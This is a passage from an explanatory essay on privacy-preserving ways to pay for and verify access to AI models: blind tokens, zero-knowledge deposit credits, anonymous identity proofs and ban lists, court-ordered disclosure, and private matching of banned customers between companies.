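Other details can still identify her. *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, by Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), warns that customers may need a service such as Tor to hide their IP addresses. A dishonest seller could also sign each customer's tokens with a different key, then use the key to tell who is spending them. Customers therefore need a way to check that everyone gets the same key.

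### Where such tokens are in use

Davidson and colleagues describe Privacy Pass, a system in which one party checks something about a user, an issuer signs tokens, and a website accepts them. One company may do more than one of these jobs. The check is often a puzzle that shows the user probably isn't an automated program, but it can also be a paid subscription. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), the company's network handles billions of these tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Most of this traffic is therefore unrelated to buying AI.

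Leo, the AI assistant in the Brave web browser, is closer to Alice's credit. When Brave launched a paid version for $15 a month, it gave subscribers unlinkable tokens to prove they had paid. Brave says it can't connect a subscriber's purchase details or email address with their use of Leo. Apple uses RSA blind signatures to authorise requests to its cloud AI, according to the security company IronCore Labs.

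Some smaller projects offer the same separation for other companies' models. The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* gives each chat session a new short-lived API key, which the user obtains with a blind-signed ticket. The model's developer can't tell whether a hundred requests came from one person or a hundred. Such a service resembles a Chinese transfer station, except that it has no database useful to an investigator.

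The developer still receives the text of each request. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could use that text to recognise the writer in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They took real conversations from two public collections, treated the older ones as belonging to known accounts, and matched the newest quarter to them by similarity of content and style. Among about 30 programmers who used coding agents, the method correctly identified 50% to 75% from at least one conversation. Among 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot, it identified up to 10%. Software that rewrote the prompts to disguise the author made almost no difference.

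Both results allowed false matches for up to 10% of people who had no known account. Suppose an anonymous service has 10,000 general users, 1,000 of whom also have a named account with the developer. At those rates, the developer would correctly identify about 100 people and wrongly match about 900 others. An investigator could use a match as a lead, but it would be poor grounds for a search. Even so, a programmer's text may reveal more than the payment does.

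### Anonymous API credits with a deposit

A blind token has a fixed value, but nobody knows in advance what a request to a model will cost. In a reply to *ZK API Usage Credits*, a 2026 proposal by Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Buterin, one user reported having to keep more than $5 available for requests that cost about a cent on average. The proposal handles the unpredictable cost by giving refunds.

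Suppose Alice deposits 100 USDC in a smart contract and registers a code computed from a secret key. With each request, her software sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the seller that one of the depositors made the request and has enough credit left, without revealing anything else. The seller reserves its maximum price, say $1, and refunds what the request didn't use. If Alice's first 50 requests cost 20 cents each, she gets back $40, so she can make at least 140 requests in total instead of 100.

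Each request uses up a numbered ticket. To stop Alice from using one twice, the scheme makes her reveal one point on a straight line with every request. Her secret key is the height at which the line starts, the ticket determines its slope, and the text of the request determines which point she reveals. It takes two points to work out the line. Suppose her key is 12 and the slope for one ticket is 4. A request at position 3 reveals a height of 24. If she uses the same ticket for another request at position 10, she reveals a height of 52. The height rose by 28 over 7 steps, so the slope is 4, and the line started at 24 − 3 × 4 = 12, which is her key.

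Anyone who works out the key can take her deposit. They can also recompute the codes of her earlier tickets, which would link all her past requests to the address that made the deposit. If she funded that address from an exchange, the exchange could identify her.

For other abuse, such as asking for instructions to build a weapon, Alice would put up a second deposit. The seller could have the contract destroy this money but couldn't keep it, so it would gain nothing directly by accusing honest customers. The ledger would record each penalty with the ticket's code and any evidence the seller chose to post. Anyone could see how often a seller imposed penalties, but not the names of the customers it penalised.

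The ticket's code is meant to hide which deposit it belongs to, and the published steps don't explain how the contract would find the right one. If the contract visibly reduced Alice's deposit, everyone would learn which address had sent the offending request. The penalty also comes after the request, so it would deter someone who stands to lose more than they gain, but probably not an extortionist who has staked $50 and expects to make $100,000.

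Replies to the proposal raised further problems. The first deposit is public, so if activity from a new customer begins minutes later, an observer could guess who the customer is. A customer might also make nine requests and then double-spend to recover their deposit before the seller collects its money. Another objection was that identity and money-laundering rules would prevent developers such as OpenAI from adopting the scheme. One group has built a demonstration, but it leaves out the rate limits and penalties, so the hardest parts remain untested.

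### Proving that a customer passed an identity check

Customers can also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about themselves. In Green's example, someone with a digitally signed driving licence proves that they are over 25 and live in the United States but not in New York, without revealing their name, address or date of birth. An AI customer could similarly prove that a bank or an identity-checking company had verified them, and that they were from a country the developer serves.

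Persona, which checks identity documents for Anthropic, announced something similar for age checks in July 2026. According to Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026), the company can bill for each check but can't connect the use of a credential to the business that obtained it.

Such proofs could keep out some barred customers, provided the checking company looked into who owned each customer. They wouldn't stop a front company whose paperwork was in order, or someone who borrowed a verified person's credential.

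Lending is a serious problem because a reseller could use one credential for all its customers without the seller noticing. Green describes a way to limit this, in which software combines the credential's secret key with the date and a counter to produce a different serial number for each use. If the proof accepts only counters from 0 to 99, the 101st use in a day must repeat a serial number, and the seller refuses it. A reseller with 300 customers who each send 20 requests a day would then need credentials from 60 verified people instead of one. A thief who copied one credential could still use it up to the limit.

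A seller can also ban a customer for misuse without knowing who they are. At each visit, the seller sends the customer a new random number, and the customer's software combines it with their secret key to produce a code. If the customer asks for help with an attack, the seller adds that number and code to a ban list. On later visits, every customer has to prove that their key didn't produce any of the codes on the list, which the banned customer can't do. Each ban adds work for honest customers, who have to prove 100 extra statements per visit if the list has 100 bans.

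Ordinary Privacy Pass tokens don't allow such bans, because a customer can keep spending tokens they already have. Cloudflare describes a newer design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, in which the seller replaces the customer's credential after every request and can ban someone by not issuing the next one. But the seller can base that decision only on the current request and any running balance the credential carries. With unlinkable credentials, Anthropic would still have seen the similar prompts in its distillation case, but it couldn't have grouped them by account to identify which customers to ban.

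Unlinkable proofs would make undeclared training harder to detect. A developer that split a training run among four cloud providers could give each a valid proof, and the providers couldn't tell that they had the same customer. The few companies that rent tens of thousands of chips negotiate contracts under their own names anyway, so there is little reason to offer them anonymity.

Users have to trust the company that checks their documents, since it sees everything on them. Some designs also tie the credential to a security chip in the user's phone. Green points out that the security of these systems depends on the weakest phones in circulation, because someone who breaks into one can copy its credential.

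Cloudflare also warns that a system built to prove one thing can soon be used to demand proof of others. A seller that first asks customers to prove they are real people could later require an Apple or Google account, which would shut out people who have neither.

### Disclosure on a court order

A developer could also attach an encrypted copy of the customer's identity to each request. The developer couldn't read it, but a trustee could decrypt it if a court ordered disclosure. The customer's software would have to prove that the encrypted identity matched the verified one. Otherwise, a misuser could enter someone else's identity.

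To avoid relying on one trustee, the designers could split the decryption key using the same property of straight lines. The key would be the line's starting height, and a court, a privacy regulator and the developer would each hold one point on the line. Any two of them could work out the key together, but none could alone. In practice, they would use their shares to decrypt one name at a time without assembling the key, because anyone who obtained the whole key could read every name.

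This would be most useful against harmful use by an ordinary customer. The developer can see that someone has asked for help with an attack, and the court can identify that customer without exposing the rest. If the access was stolen, the court would get the victim's name, and if the account was resold, it would get the name of the reseller or whoever lent their identity. A barred customer would remain hidden until investigators had a reason to seek a court order. The court could also identify the company behind a suspicious chip rental, but the provider would first have to notice the rental.

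Customers would have to trust that two of the three trustees never collude, get hacked or give in to a government that wants to identify its critics. They would also have to trust the software, since a tampered-with version could hide identifying data in tokens that look normal to an auditor. The arrangement would still protect customers better than they are protected now, when a subpoena is usually enough to get a name and the developer can look it up whenever it likes.

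### Private matching between companies

When a developer bans a customer for misuse, that person can open an account with a competitor the same day. Two developers could prevent this by exchanging lists of banned customers, but each would then learn about people who had never been its customers. Private matching, which cryptographers call private set intersection, reveals only the customers who appear on both lists.

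Exchanging hashes of phone numbers wouldn't be private enough. There are at most 100 billion eleven-digit numbers, and a computer that hashes a billion a second would try them all in under two minutes. The companies instead encrypt each entry twice, once with each company's secret key, using a method that gives the same result in either order.

In a toy version, both companies divide each result by 23 and keep only the remainder. A customer appears on both lists as the number 5. The first company's secret is 3, so it cubes 5 to get 125, which leaves 10, and sends 10 to the second company. The second company's secret is 7, so it raises 10 to the power 7, which leaves 14. For its own entry, the second company raises 5 to the power 7, which leaves 17, and sends 17 to the first company, which cubes it and also gets 14. Because the results agree, both companies know they have a match. An entry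 that only one company holds produces a number that the other can't recognise. As with blind signatures, real systems use enormous numbers.

Matching could catch people banned for harmful use, known resellers and barred companies if they reused a card, phone number or identity document. Virtual and stolen cards would cause the same errors as they do when one developer links its own accounts by card.

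Cloud companies could also use private matching to find a training run split among them. Each could enter its customers that rent more than 5,000 chips, identified by their ultimate owners. A match would show the companies, or a regulator, which customers' computing to add up, without revealing each company's other large customers to its competitors. This depends on good information about ownership, and antitrust law could still be an obstacle.

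Matching requires companies to know something about their customers, so it can't be used on people who pay with fully unlinkable tokens. A developer could still run the match when it sells the tokens and has the buyer's card details, then keep later use of the tokens private.

Customers have to trust the companies to list only genuine suspects, because the mathematics hides entries that don't match but doesn't check whether they belong on the list. A company that wanted to know whether a journalist had an account with its rival could add her phone number to its own list and see whether it matched. The result would show whether she was a customer if the companies matched their whole customer lists, but only whether the rival had banned her if they matched just banned customers.
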